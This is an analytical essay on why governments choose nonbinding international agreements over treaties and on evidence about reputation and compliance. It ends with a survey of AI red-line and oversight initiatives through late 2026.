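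They would do better still by signing the nonbinding text now and replacing it with the treaty a year later, which is worth 14.1. Speed therefore explains why states start with a nonbinding text better than it explains why they keep it. In this example, they would keep it only if the trouble of ratifying the treaty outweighed the 1.6 they would gain by switching.

States also choose nonbinding commitments when they want to avoid publicity. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States privately told Moscow that it expected to remove American missiles from Turkey. A treaty could not have kept this private, because ratification is public and states register their treaties with the United Nations. Lipson thinks the concession probably changed Soviet behaviour little, but that secrecy let Washington offer it without seeming to give way.

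Washington wanted to avoid the damage from being seen to make the promise, whereas the loss avoidance theory concerns only the damage from breaking it. States with this motive should choose an informal agreement even when both are certain to keep it, if some ally or voter would object to it. They also give up much of reputation's support for compliance, since outsiders can't hold a state to a promise they have never heard of.

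### Avoiding the legislature

An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. John Kerry, Barack Obama's secretary of state, told Congress that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Bradley and colleagues regard this as the main reason the Obama administration insisted that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the emissions targets in the Paris climate agreement be nonbinding. The administration then carried out both with powers Congress had already delegated, waiving sanctions on Iran and writing new emissions rules.

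The loss avoidance theory could also explain why the Iran deal was nonbinding, because both sides were likely to be tempted to break it. But if the two governments had chosen a nonbinding deal to avoid wasted penalties, both should have wanted one, whereas Iran insisted that the deal was binding. In the talks on the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear arms, George W. Bush proposed a nonbinding agreement. Vladimir Putin insisted on a treaty, partly to make sure of a firm American commitment, and the Senate wanted one too. In both cases, the other government sought the firmer promise, as one would expect if the American president was protecting his own freedom of action.

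Two prominent cases can't establish a rule. American officials told Bradley and colleagues that foreign partners often prefer nonbinding texts. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that many foreign agencies can't sign a binding agreement themselves, and that in Colombia, for example, the agency would have to go to the country's highest authority. This preference also stems from the difficulty of concluding an agreement rather than the consequences of breaking it.

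The three scholars' study also shows how common such agreements are. One of its two databases holds more than 800 joint statements, mostly from the White House and the State Department. The other holds more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements, which often look like treaties, with numbered articles and termination clauses. The formal agreements were harder to find, since only 11 of the 82 agencies and offices examined had substantial collections online. The scholars therefore filed 23 requests under the Freedom of Information Act and sued the three least responsive departments. The formal agreements came from 34 agencies, and the Department of Defense had the most, with 540.

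The scholars compared these texts with a complete set of the binding executive agreements that the State Department reported to Congress between 1989 and 2016. Presidents conclude executive agreements without the Senate's treaty procedure. Binding agreements became less common, and by the end of the period the nonbinding ones in the databases were beginning to outnumber them. Bill Clinton signed an average of 257 executive agreements a year, and Barack Obama signed 148. The number of treaties sent to the Senate fell from about 23 a year to about five.

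Some of the apparent rise in nonbinding agreements may come from better filing, since agencies are less likely to have digitised their older records. Missing documents could also mean that the count is far too low. The Defense Department identified 6,000 documents that might fall under the scholars' request but had handed over only several hundred when the study went to press. Nearly all the officials interviewed said that their agencies were relying more on nonbinding texts, so the trend is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

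Most of the experts and officials whom Bradley and colleagues surveyed in other countries also reported an increase in nonbinding agreements. In Mexico, 70 percent of the agreements that ministries now submit to the foreign ministry for review are nonbinding, and Canada concludes hundreds of such arrangements a year. The Dutch respondent had seen no increase. Some others said they could not be sure, because their governments don't publish these texts.

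Canada's government can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament, so an obstructive legislature can't be the main reason it chooses nonbinding texts. It requires central approval for nonbinding texts too. The survey respondents mentioned closer cooperation between regulators, speed, flexibility and confidentiality.

A change in American law makes it possible to test whether officials have chosen nonbinding texts largely to avoid scrutiny. Since September 2023, the executive branch has had to report to Congress, and publish, nonbinding agreements that could significantly affect foreign policy. Agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt. If avoiding scrutiny was a major motive, nonbinding texts should become rarer in the departments that now have to report them, compared with the exempt ones. If the main attraction was speed, the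 new law should make little difference.

### Agreements that nobody wants to break

Most of the formal agreements in the American database concern routine matters. Regulatory cooperation appears in 57 percent of them and information exchange in 53 percent, and many contain both. In one, American and Canadian agencies agreed to work together against counterfeit and smuggled alcohol and tobacco. If one side stops helping, the other can stop too, without either losing a large investment.

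In a pure coordination game, no state gains by deviating, so the legal form has no effect on compliance. Under the loss avoidance theory, states then have almost no reason to prefer a treaty or a nonbinding text, and something as small as paperwork can decide the choice. An official at the Federal Trade Commission described the State Department's review of a nonbinding text as an exchange of emails, in which the department might ask the agency to replace "shall" with "intend to".

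Coordination thus explains soft law only when combined with the saving in effort that Lipson describes. Together, the two predict many nonbinding texts among agreements that states almost never break, whereas the loss avoidance theory predicts them where breach is likely. The American evidence on everyday agreements between agencies fits the first prediction better.

The coordination explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because an agency exchanging information may want to receive more than it gives, or may leak what it receives. A fifth of the agreements contain confidentiality rules. The official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that her office generally prefers binding agreements for sharing information because they put more emphasis on the commitment.

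### Uncertainty, sovereignty and compromise

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal 2000) gives reasons that apply to more serious agreements. Abbott and Snidal define hard law as precise, binding rules that a third party has authority to interpret. Weakening any of these three features makes an agreement softer. They argue that softer agreements are easier to reach, help states deal with uncertainty, infringe less on sovereignty and make compromise easier.

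A government may choose a nonbinding text because it is uncertain about its own future or about its partner. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said the agency usually prefers nonbinding agreements because its funding might be cut. The Justice Department's antitrust division uses them with countries such as China, India and Russia, where the relationship is less developed. One of its officials called them "trust-building exercises", and the division may move to a binding agreement once the two sides trust each other.

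Guzman's objection that soft law also frees the partner applies here. In his example, one state's breach increases the two states' combined payoff only if the violator gets more than 15, three times what it would get by complying. A state worried about its budget would therefore like loose terms for itself and strict ones for its partner, but a nonbinding agreement can't give it both.

The objection is weaker when nobody yet knows whether the rule is a good one. Two governments that set a limit on a little-studied chemical may both want to change it once more research is done. The loss avoidance theory also predicts soft law under uncertainty, but the states' later behavior could show which explanation is right. States that chose soft law so they could learn should revise the terms or move on to a treaty, while states that chose it to limit their losses should sometimes violate the agreement.

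Sovereignty gives a clearer contrast. A state that lets outsiders judge its policies gives up some control over them, even if it always complies. By contrast, a penalty for breach should not worry a government that is certain to keep its promise. If such a government still refuses to sign a treaty, it probably objects to the loss of control. (The test is less reliable when the treaty includes a tribunal that might rule wrongly.)

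The Paris Agreement, a treaty with nonbinding targets, shows compromise most clearly. Its clause on emissions cuts by developed countries uses "should" rather than "shall", which allowed the United States to join an agreement that is binding in other respects. Such mixed texts make sense when the parties want different degrees of obligation. The loss avoidance theory, which treats the parties as jointly choosing the best form, predicts them less directly.

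### Letting a few states change the rule

A treaty is hard to change because each member can refuse its consent or demand something in exchange for it, which economists call the hold-up problem. Meyer (2009), in *Soft Law as Delegation*, argues that states use soft law to avoid this problem. If deviating from a rule carries only a small penalty, the states with the strongest interest in the rule will try changes on their own. Other states can then follow them, so the group has in effect delegated the revision of the rule to a few members.

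In Meyer's view, breaches of soft law may be how a rule improves, although Guzman counts them as a drawback. Meyer predicts that states will choose nonbinding texts when a rule will need revision and a few states care about it much more than the rest. He also predicts that other states will often copy a deviation instead of punishing it.

His example is the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that export nuclear materials and technology. The guidelines are nonbinding, but national laws give them legal effect. The group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. From 1992, its guidelines ruled out most nuclear sales to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to international inspection, except the five recognised nuclear powers, and India refused to open all of its sites. In September 2008, at the United States' urging, the group exempted India from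 this condition, and no member had to ratify the change.

The India exemption only partly fits delegation theory. One powerful state with a strong interest led the change, as Meyer would expect. But the group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that held out until the last days. Soft law is supposed to avoid this hold-up problem.

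A defender of the theory could answer that the holdouts gave way because the United States might have gone ahead without them. Russia had set some precedent in 2001 by supplying fuel to India's Tarapur reactors despite objections from other members. However, Congress had made the group's approval a condition of American nuclear trade with India, so Washington was not free to ignore the guidelines. Russia's sale is a better example of a state deviating on its own, but other suppliers did not follow it at the time.

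Meyer accepts that delegation sacrifices some equality between states for more efficient rules. The India exception also shows that a change can benefit the state proposing it and disadvantage others. Many countries had given up the option of nuclear weapons and expected access to civilian nuclear trade in return, but India now had both the weapons and the trade.

Guzman and Meyer describe another way that rules can change without every state's consent. An international tribunal's judgment binds only the parties to the case, but its interpretation of a rule affects every state subject to that rule. They argue that states give institutions this power so that law can develop when unanimous agreement is impossible. Their argument explains soft law that no government negotiated, so it complements the other theories more than it competes with them.

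### Pledges, contracts and depth

Raustiala rejects Guzman's view that treaties and soft law differ only in degree. He calls binding agreements contracts and nonbinding ones pledges. Depth and monitoring can vary gradually, but in his view an agreement is either legally binding or it isn't. Before signing the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 accord on security and human rights in Europe, Gerald Ford stressed that it was not a treaty and was not legally binding.

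Some consequences of making a text binding also have little to do with reputation. In *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a presentation to European officials, Hathaway notes that negotiators may want a binding text so that they can use domestic courts. The American aviation regulator requires a binding agreement for any exchange of money or staff, so that it can recover its expenses and use waivers to protect its staff from liability.

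The American database suggests that lower-ranking officials distinguish less carefully between binding and nonbinding texts. The State Department advises against the word "shall" in nonbinding texts, but Bradley and colleagues found it in 45 percent of the formal ones and in 31 percent of those that expressly say they are nonbinding. Governments sometimes disagree about whether a text they signed is binding. In the 1990s, the United States regarded certain defence memoranda as binding, while Australia, Canada and Britain did not. Raustiala's distinction is legally sound, but it can explain a government's choice only where its officials knew which kind of text they were writing.

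Raustiala also argues that states trade legal form against depth. If campaigners push negotiators to make an agreement binding, governments become more cautious about what they promise, and the terms or the monitoring become weaker. The same governments may accept a more demanding target in a nonbinding pledge.

The best illustration comes from the North Sea and the Baltic, two of the cases in a 1998 book on environmental commitments edited by David Victor, Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff. Binding conventions from the 1970s covered pollution from land in both seas, but progress under them was slow. In 1987, ministers from the North Sea countries pledged in a nonbinding declaration to cut the nutrients and dangerous substances entering the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. The Baltic countries adopted a similar target in 1988. The editors concluded that the declarations had led to more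 ambitious commitments than the treaties and had done more to change what governments did.

Most North Sea countries roughly halved their phosphorus pollution but fell well short of the declarations' target for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. A treaty with the same targets would have left many governments in breach of international law, and they would probably have refused to sign it. The declarations can't be credited with all of the cuts, because a toxic algal bloom and the deaths of thousands of seals in 1988 alarmed the public around the North Sea, and governments might have acted anyway.

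Legal scholars whom Bradley and colleagues quote say that the Baltic declaration also helped prepare the way for a new convention in 1992. That sequence fits both the argument from speed and Raustiala's.

The trade-off doesn't clearly distinguish Raustiala's account from Guzman's, because a state that loses less by breaking a text can also risk promising more in it. The accounts differ over whether form is chosen before content. Raustiala expects campaigners' demand for a treaty to weaken its content, while Guzman expects two governments to choose form and content together for the greatest total value. Researchers would also need to say which kind of depth they mean. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, make this point about the related claim that deeper agreements attract fewer members. A declaration, for example,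 may have precise obligations but weak monitoring and dispute settlement.

### Texts written to weaken other texts

Each of these explanations concerns a single agreement. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue that existing law also affects whether states choose a binding or nonbinding text. Earlier writers had treated soft law as either an alternative to treaties or a supplement that fills in their details. Shaffer and Pollack add that a state unhappy with an existing rule may promote a new text to undermine it.

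They illustrate this with the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The Americans relied on World Trade Organization rules, which require food restrictions to have a scientific basis. The Europeans wanted more room for precaution and supported a separate treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which gives importing countries more freedom to refuse such products. Both sides also fought over the nonbinding food standards of the Codex Alimentarius, an international body. Because the trade rules refer to those standards, a Codex text could influence a trade ruling.

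Shaffer and Pollack conclude that soft law can lose its advantages when it conflicts with treaties. Negotiators who expect a nonbinding text to count in a legal dispute bargain over it as hard as they would over a treaty, and stop sharing information freely. The treaties also become less certain, because each side can point to a rival text that supports its position. These effects are most likely when powerful states disagree about who should bear the burden of a rule. When they agree, soft law tends to develop gradually into treaties, as earlier writers expected.

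Their prediction about form also differs from Guzman's. They expect a state that wants to counter an existing rule to choose a treaty if it is sure of its interests and can gather enough support, and a nonbinding text otherwise. Its choice then depends on how many allies it has, not on how likely anyone is to break the new text.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can rarely tell from a single agreement which of these explanations is right. The Iran deal, for example, may have been left nonbinding to avoid Congress, to limit losses, or both. The table therefore lists the evidence researchers would need from many agreements.

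| Explanation | States should choose a nonbinding text when | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoidance | Breach is likely and a treaty would prevent few breaches | Both partners prefer the weaker form, and accept a stronger one if the penalty is a payment to the victim |
| Speed | They want to start cooperating soon | A treaty replaces the text once there is time |
| Low visibility | An ally or voters would object to the promise | Such texts become rarer when a law requires publication |
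| Avoiding ratification | The legislature would refuse or delay | Their use follows the government's strength in the legislature, not the temptation to cheat |
| Coordination, with less paperwork | Nobody gains by deviating | States almost never break these texts |
| Uncertainty | The problem or the partner is new | States revise the terms or move to a treaty as they learn |
| Sovereignty | They object to outside control | Governments that are certain to comply still refuse a treaty |
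| Compromise | The parties want different degrees of obligation | One agreement combines binding and nonbinding clauses |
| Delegation | The rule will need revision and a few states care most | Others copy a deviation instead of punishing it |
| Form against depth | They want a demanding target | The same governments promise more in a declaration than in a treaty on the same subject |
| Weakening an existing rule | They dislike the rule but lack support for a new treaty | The new text contradicts the old one, and its sponsors are those who lost the earlier negotiation |

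## Measured effects of reputation on compliance

All the theories of soft law depend on how much a government loses by breaking its word, and most figures for that loss have so far been invented. Researchers have tried to measure it using evidence from currency policy, bond markets, opinion surveys and public rankings of governments. Their main difficulty is that governments choose which promises to make, so those that sign an agreement usually differ from those that stay out even before the agreement could affect them.

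### How signing can look like an effect

Suppose that 100 states fall into two equal groups. States in the first group favor open markets and impose currency controls in 20 percent of years, while states in the second impose them in 80 percent. A treaty against currency controls then opens for signature. Forty states from the first group and 10 from the second sign it, but it changes no state's policy.

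The signatories will impose controls in 32 percent of years and the non-signatories in 68 percent. A researcher who compared the two groups would credit the treaty with a reduction of 36 percentage points, although it had no effect. If she could tell the two kinds of state apart, she could compare signatories with non-signatories of the same kind and would find no difference. Statisticians try to do this by adjusting for factors they can measure, such as income or trade, but they have no data on how strongly a finance minister believes in open markets.

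This is selection bias, and it is one reason Downs and colleagues refused to conclude from good compliance that enforcement hardly matters.

Comparing treaties with nonbinding texts is harder still, because governments choose the legal form too. If they prefer soft law where they expect to violate their commitments, as the loss avoidance theory predicts, compliance with nonbinding texts will be worse even if legal form has no effect. Selection could also bias the comparison the other way. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democratic leaders expect voters to punish a breach and may therefore avoid the more legalised environmental treaties. Those treaties would then lack some of the governments under most pressure to comply. Nonbinding texts may also contain more demanding commitments, as the North Sea declarations did. Compliance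 rates alone therefore can't show which form works better.

### A rule about paying foreign bills

One long argument over selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. Governments that accept it promise to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current bills. Members don't have to accept it, and many waited decades to do so, but they can't withdraw their acceptance. The IMF publishes information on each member's restrictions. It offers no direct reward for accepting the article and has very rarely used its formal penalties for breaking it, so governments that keep the promise must have some other reason to.

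Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, with about 3,100 yearly observations. She tested whether accepting Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement made a government less likely to restrict payments, adjusting for economic growth, currency reserves, trade shocks and the country's recent policy. Among countries that had restrictions the year before, she estimated an 87 percent chance of restrictions for a government that had not accepted Article VIII and 69 percent for an otherwise similar government that had.

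The 18-point difference grew to about 27 points for countries two years past their last restriction, then faded. After five years without restrictions, the chance of a relapse was 5.8 percent without the commitment and 3.5 percent with it. Simmons thinks the commitment matters most in the first few years because governments are then trying to regain the markets' confidence, and that habit takes over later.

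She supports this reading with evidence on breaches among countries that had accepted the rule. Governments with a strong reputation for the rule of law at home broke it much less often. The estimated chance of a breach was 45 percentage points lower for a government with a high score than for one with a low score on a scale that a risk analysis firm sold to investors. Democracy made no clear difference. Countries that borrowed from the IMF were more likely to have restrictions, so the Fund does not seem to have used its loans to enforce the rule.

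Governments also broke the promise more often when their neighbours did. This fits the idea that observers learn little about a government from a breach that even reliable governments commit, but a crisis that hits a whole region could produce the same pattern. Simmons adjusted for several economic shocks and acknowledged that she could not completely rule out that explanation.

A larger gap in her study is that it measures what governments did but includes no figures for the interest rates or investment of countries that broke the rule. It therefore does not show what violators lost, and reputation is her explanation for the pattern, not something she observed. Governments with strong courts may instead comply because their officials are used to obeying rules, or because a firm could sue them.

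In the same analysis, using IMF credit was associated with a 34-point rise in the chance of restrictions, almost twice the 18-point change associated with the legal commitment. Countries borrow from the IMF when they are short of foreign currency, so economic trouble probably mattered more than the commitment.

### Did the treaty constrain or only screen?

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, reanalysed Simmons's data and found that much of the decline in payment restrictions came before countries accepted Article VIII. In the unadjusted data, countries that had accepted it restricted payments in 26 percent of years, compared with 76 percent for the others. But over roughly the last four years before they accepted, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. During those years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that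 of countries that had already accepted. Even long before accepting, they restricted payments less than countries that never accepted.

The IMF's practice helps to explain this. It generally urged a country to remove its restrictions before accepting the legal obligation, so countries that followed this advice were already complying when they accepted.

Von Stein then tried to remove the influence of unmeasured differences between countries. Her statistical model predicts which countries accept Article VIII and which restrict payments, and checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. Suppose some countries accept when the model predicts from their economic data that they won't, and the same countries also have fewer restrictions than predicted. An unmeasured factor, such as a commitment to liberal policy, probably explains both. The model then attributes that part of the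 difference in restrictions to the kind of country and not to the treaty.

The correlation was fairly strong (−0.53) for countries that had accepted the legal commitment, but weaker and statistically unclear for the others. After correcting for selection, the commitment reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them and by almost nothing later. Von Stein concluded that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the ordinary method found.

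Jana von Stein thinks Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement works as a screen. Signing on takes so much political effort that governments that don't intend to keep their markets open don't bother. Investors can therefore infer from acceptance which governments are serious, even if breaking the promise carries no extra penalty. If she is right, a treaty could be more credible than soft law because it is harder to join, even if breaching either did the same damage. A nonbinding text that a minister can approve in an afternoon screens out very few governments.

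Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that has joined may later face a temptation it didn't foresee, and it then has a reputation at stake that non-members do not. They also argue that reforms made before joining may be an effect of the treaty, because a government that plans to accept may reform early to avoid an embarrassing breach. If so, Simmons's original estimate of the treaty's effect was too low.

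Von Stein anticipated the objection that governments were building a good reputation. She argued that such governments would not have relapsed after signing, yet they restricted payments more often in later years than in the year of signature. This is only weak evidence against the reputational explanation, because the IMF generally refused to let a country sign while it still had restrictions, so compliance in the signing year was bound to be unusually high.

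Simmons and Hopkins also raised a serious technical objection to von Stein's statistics. The model includes a variable marking the years after signature, and only countries that have signed can have such years. The variable therefore predicts signing perfectly, which prevents this kind of model from producing reliable estimates. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999 percent.

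They then ran von Stein's model with and without the selection correction to separate its effect from that of her other changes. The table shows by how many percentage points acceptance lowers the chance of restrictions.

| Years since last restriction | Without the selection correction | With the selection correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

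The correction removes only about four points in each of the first two rows. Most of the gap between the two original studies comes from how they model the years since a country's last restriction. Simmons fitted a smooth curve to those years, while von Stein used separate markers for the first two. If Simmons had done the same, her estimate for countries with restrictions the year before would have been within one point of von Stein's.

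Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which compares countries that had accepted with similar ones that had not, and reported effects close to the original ones. Matching makes the result depend less on the choice of model, but it can only pair countries on measured characteristics, and Von Stein was worried about unmeasured ones. The exchange therefore leaves a plausible effect of a binding promise of between 10 and 27 points for a government that has recently opened its markets, and very little for one that opened them long ago.

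### What lenders charge for a bad record

Bond markets provide a more direct measure of reputation, because investors put a price on it. Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) studied lending to governments over three centuries and found that new borrowers paid more than established ones. The difference shrank as the new borrowers built a record of repayment.

Investors also took account of circumstances. Tomz distinguishes governments that pay even in hard times, those that pay only in good times, and those that default even when they could pay. Lenders learn little when a government they already thought would pay only in good times defaults in a depression, but repayment in a depression improves its reputation. Guzman's theory predicts the same for a state that others partly trust. Tomz finds little evidence that creditors relied on gunboats or trade sanctions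 instead of reputation.

Tomz's study of government debt is the best evidence that a record of broken promises harms a government, but reputation is unusually likely to matter in lending. The obligation is exact, a missed payment is public, the government will probably need to borrow again, and each lender has its own money at risk. Interest rates also reflect a government's ability to pay as well as its willingness, and nobody can separate the two perfectly. Tomz studied formal contracts, so his results can't show what a government loses by ignoring a declaration.

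### What voters think of a broken pledge

Governments may also keep promises because their own citizens would object if they broke them. Researchers can study this for nonbinding promises using the Paris Agreement's emissions targets.

Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018, after Donald Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. They randomly assigned respondents to one of two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the United States joined the agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent within ten years. In the other, it announced that it would neither join nor make the pledge. All respondents then chose between doing nothing and passing laws that would cut emissions by 25 percent and add $32 a month to household energy bills.

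Seventy-eight percent of participants who read about a pledge chose the cut, compared with 64 percent of those who did not, even though everyone had read that the agreement set no legal or economic penalties. Because participants were randomly assigned to read about a pledge or not, the 14-point difference can't be due to selection.

The no-pledge group shows how many people would object to inaction anyway, which allows the subtraction that defines reputational exposure. The 14 points measure the loss of support among voters from breaking a nonbinding promise, not a loss of trust among foreign governments.

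Three features of the design limit what readers can conclude from the 14-point figure. Tingley and Tomz did not try to separate people who feared for the country's reputation from those who thought it wrong to break a promise. They also told people in the pledge group which policy would violate the pledge, and real politicians would be less clear about this. Finally, people in the other group read that their government had refused to join, and some may have followed its lead, so the 14 points could combine the effect of a promise with the effect of a refusal.

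The effect of a pledge depended on how much the policy would cost households. Most people supported cheap measures and rejected very expensive ones whether or not the government had made a pledge. A pledge turned minority support into majority support only for moderately expensive measures. This closely resembles the fishery example, in which the form of the promise matters only in moderately bad years, but here the comparison is between a pledge and no pledge.

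An ambitious target also reduced support for practical policies that fell short of it. In another choice, people could support a 10 percent cut that would add $10 a month. After a pledge of 25 percent, that cut counted as a violation. A target set too low made weak policies look acceptable. A nonbinding target can therefore change how voters judge a policy.

Foreign criticism can increase domestic disapproval of noncompliance. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz 2022) reports further experiments on national samples of Americans. All participants imagined that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent. The experiments randomly varied whether the United States complied, whether other countries publicly criticised it, which countries did so, and how the American government replied.

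Criticism moved opinion towards compliance mainly when the government had partly kept its pledge. It had little effect on a government that had fully kept its pledge, since voters could see that the complaint was unfair. It also had little effect on one that had done nothing. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that voters already disapprove of a government that ignores its promise, so criticism adds nothing new. Criticism from allies worked no better than criticism from other countries. Democrats and independents responded more than Republicans did.

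When the government admitted fault and apologised, the criticism became much less effective, though some of its effect remained. A defiant reply changed little. A government that falls short of a nonbinding promise may therefore recover much of its standing at home by apologising, at least the first time.

These experiments measure approval of hypothetical events in one country. Research on human rights suggests that foreign criticism can provoke defiance or have no effect. Criticism could work better on climate policy than on torture or war, where it may feel more like an attack on the nation. The experiments also didn't vary the legal status of the pledge, so they can't show whether voters would have been angrier about a broken treaty.

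### Grades without a binding promise

Some international bodies publish lists of governments that fall short of a standard, which makes a breach easy to see. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, issues nonbinding recommendations for combating money laundering and terrorist financing, assesses governments against them, and names those with serious failings.

Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that blacklisted governments made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others did. She attributes this largely to banks and investors, who treat the blacklist as information about risk and may lend less to listed countries. The pressure is therefore mostly financial, although a published judgment triggers it.

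A bank that avoids a listed country is worried about handling criminal money and about its own regulators, not about whether the country's government would keep an unrelated treaty, such as one on fisheries. It would react the same way if the government had never promised anything, so its reaction doesn't quite reflect reputation in Guzman's sense.

In 2001, the UN Security Council issued a binding order that all states make terrorist financing a crime. Some governments that had not fully obeyed it acted after a body with no legal authority put them on a list. A clear public judgment and the prospect of losing business seem to have influenced these governments more than the order's binding force.

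The US State Department publishes an annual report that grades other countries' efforts against human trafficking and places them in tiers. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that governments were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when they were on its watch list. They attribute this to social pressure, since governments dislike a poor public grade.

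Money could also explain part of this response, because American law allows the president to withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier. The watch list, one step above that tier, doesn't itself cost a country aid. The response to it is therefore better evidence that the grade matters, although governments on the list may also consider the consequences of dropping further. Neither study cleanly separates the effect of embarrassment from the effect of lost money. Passing a new criminal law is also an easy way to improve a grade, and it may not put many traffickers in prison.

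Selection affects these studies as well, because assessors decide whom to examine and list, and they may list governments that were already under pressure to reform. The graded governments also may not have promised the United States anything. If a bad grade damages a government's reputation, it mainly damages its reputation as a good citizen, so the loss can't be counted as reputational damage from breaking a commitment.

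### The average treaty

Studies of single agreements may be unrepresentative because scholars tend to choose the interesting ones. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, collected 224 studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed able to improve treaties in other fields, such as human rights, the environment and security.

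The result fits the theory's account of trade, where partners can hurt a violator without hurting themselves much. It counts against the idea that concern for reputation alone makes most treaties work. If reputation were enough, human rights and environmental treaties should have shown more consistent effects, since they too are public promises to many states.

Governments may accept enforcement mostly in agreements they already intend to keep, which could make enforcement look more effective than it is. An average can also hide effects in particular countries. Human rights treaties, for example, can improve a government's conduct where campaigners are organised and courts are independent, according to work by Simmons that Meyer cites.

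### The missing comparison

The studies differ in whether the promise was binding and in who penalized the violator. For each result, the table also lists the most likely explanation other than reputation.

| Evidence | Was the promise binding? | Who imposes the loss | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and von Stein on currency restrictions | Yes | Investors, by inference | The governments that accepted already wanted open markets |
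| Tomz on government debt | Yes | Lenders | Ability to pay |
| Tingley and Tomz on climate pledges | No | Voters | A sense of duty, or agreement with a government that refused to join |
| Tingley and Tomz on foreign criticism | No | Voters | Criticism that changes people's view of the policy itself |
| Morse on terrorist financing | No, though a binding order covered much the same ground | Banks and investors | Lost lending |
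| Kelley and Simmons on trafficking | No promise needed | The State Department and public opinion | Fear of losing aid |

None of these studies isolates the reputational loss from breaking a nonbinding text or compares it with the loss from breaking a treaty that says the same thing. The loss avoidance theory requires the loss from breaking the treaty to be clearly larger. On this evidence, that remains an assumption, though the care governments take in choosing an agreement's legal form supports it.

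Researchers could adapt the climate experiments to test whether breaking a treaty hurts a government's reputation more than breaking a nonbinding promise. One group would read that a foreign government had promised in a treaty to limit its fishing fleet, another that it had made the same promise in a nonbinding declaration, and a third that it had promised nothing. All three groups would then read that the government let its fleet overfish, and would estimate how likely it is to keep a later promise. Comparing the first two groups would show the extra damage from breaking a treaty, and comparing the second and third would show the damage from breaking a nonbinding promise.

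Guzman's theory concerns what other governments believe, so surveys testing it should question people who negotiate. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey that reached more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts from the UN climate conferences, 77 percent of whom favoured using comparisons between countries to name and shame. Their support for shaming doesn't show that it changes policy. But a similar survey that randomly varied whether a broken promise was legally binding would measure how much more reputation respondents think a government loses by breaking a treaty than by breaking a nonbinding promise.

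## What a nonbinding AI red line puts at stake for governments

Until researchers run such a survey, estimates of what an AI red line puts at stake have to rely on the texts governments have accepted and how governments have treated those texts. By late November 2026, governments had written a lot about the dangers of AI but had prohibited very little.

### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

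The main demand for red lines comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Since September 2025, it has urged governments to reach an international agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people support it, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners. The organisers endorse no particular list of prohibitions, but their examples include bans on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI and on systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation.

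Governments had not reached such an agreement by late November. On 23 November, after a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His timeline would end almost a year after the campaign's deadline. The organisers had also suggested two smaller steps for the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines or a joint ministerial statement opening talks on a treaty, but there was no public sign of either.

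Two other texts appeared that autumn. On 21 September, 22 leaders launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published. They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. They did not define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

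On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publish non-sensitive evaluation findings, and share information about serious incidents. The declaration does not ban any use or behaviour.

The United States and China signed neither text. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any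 military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

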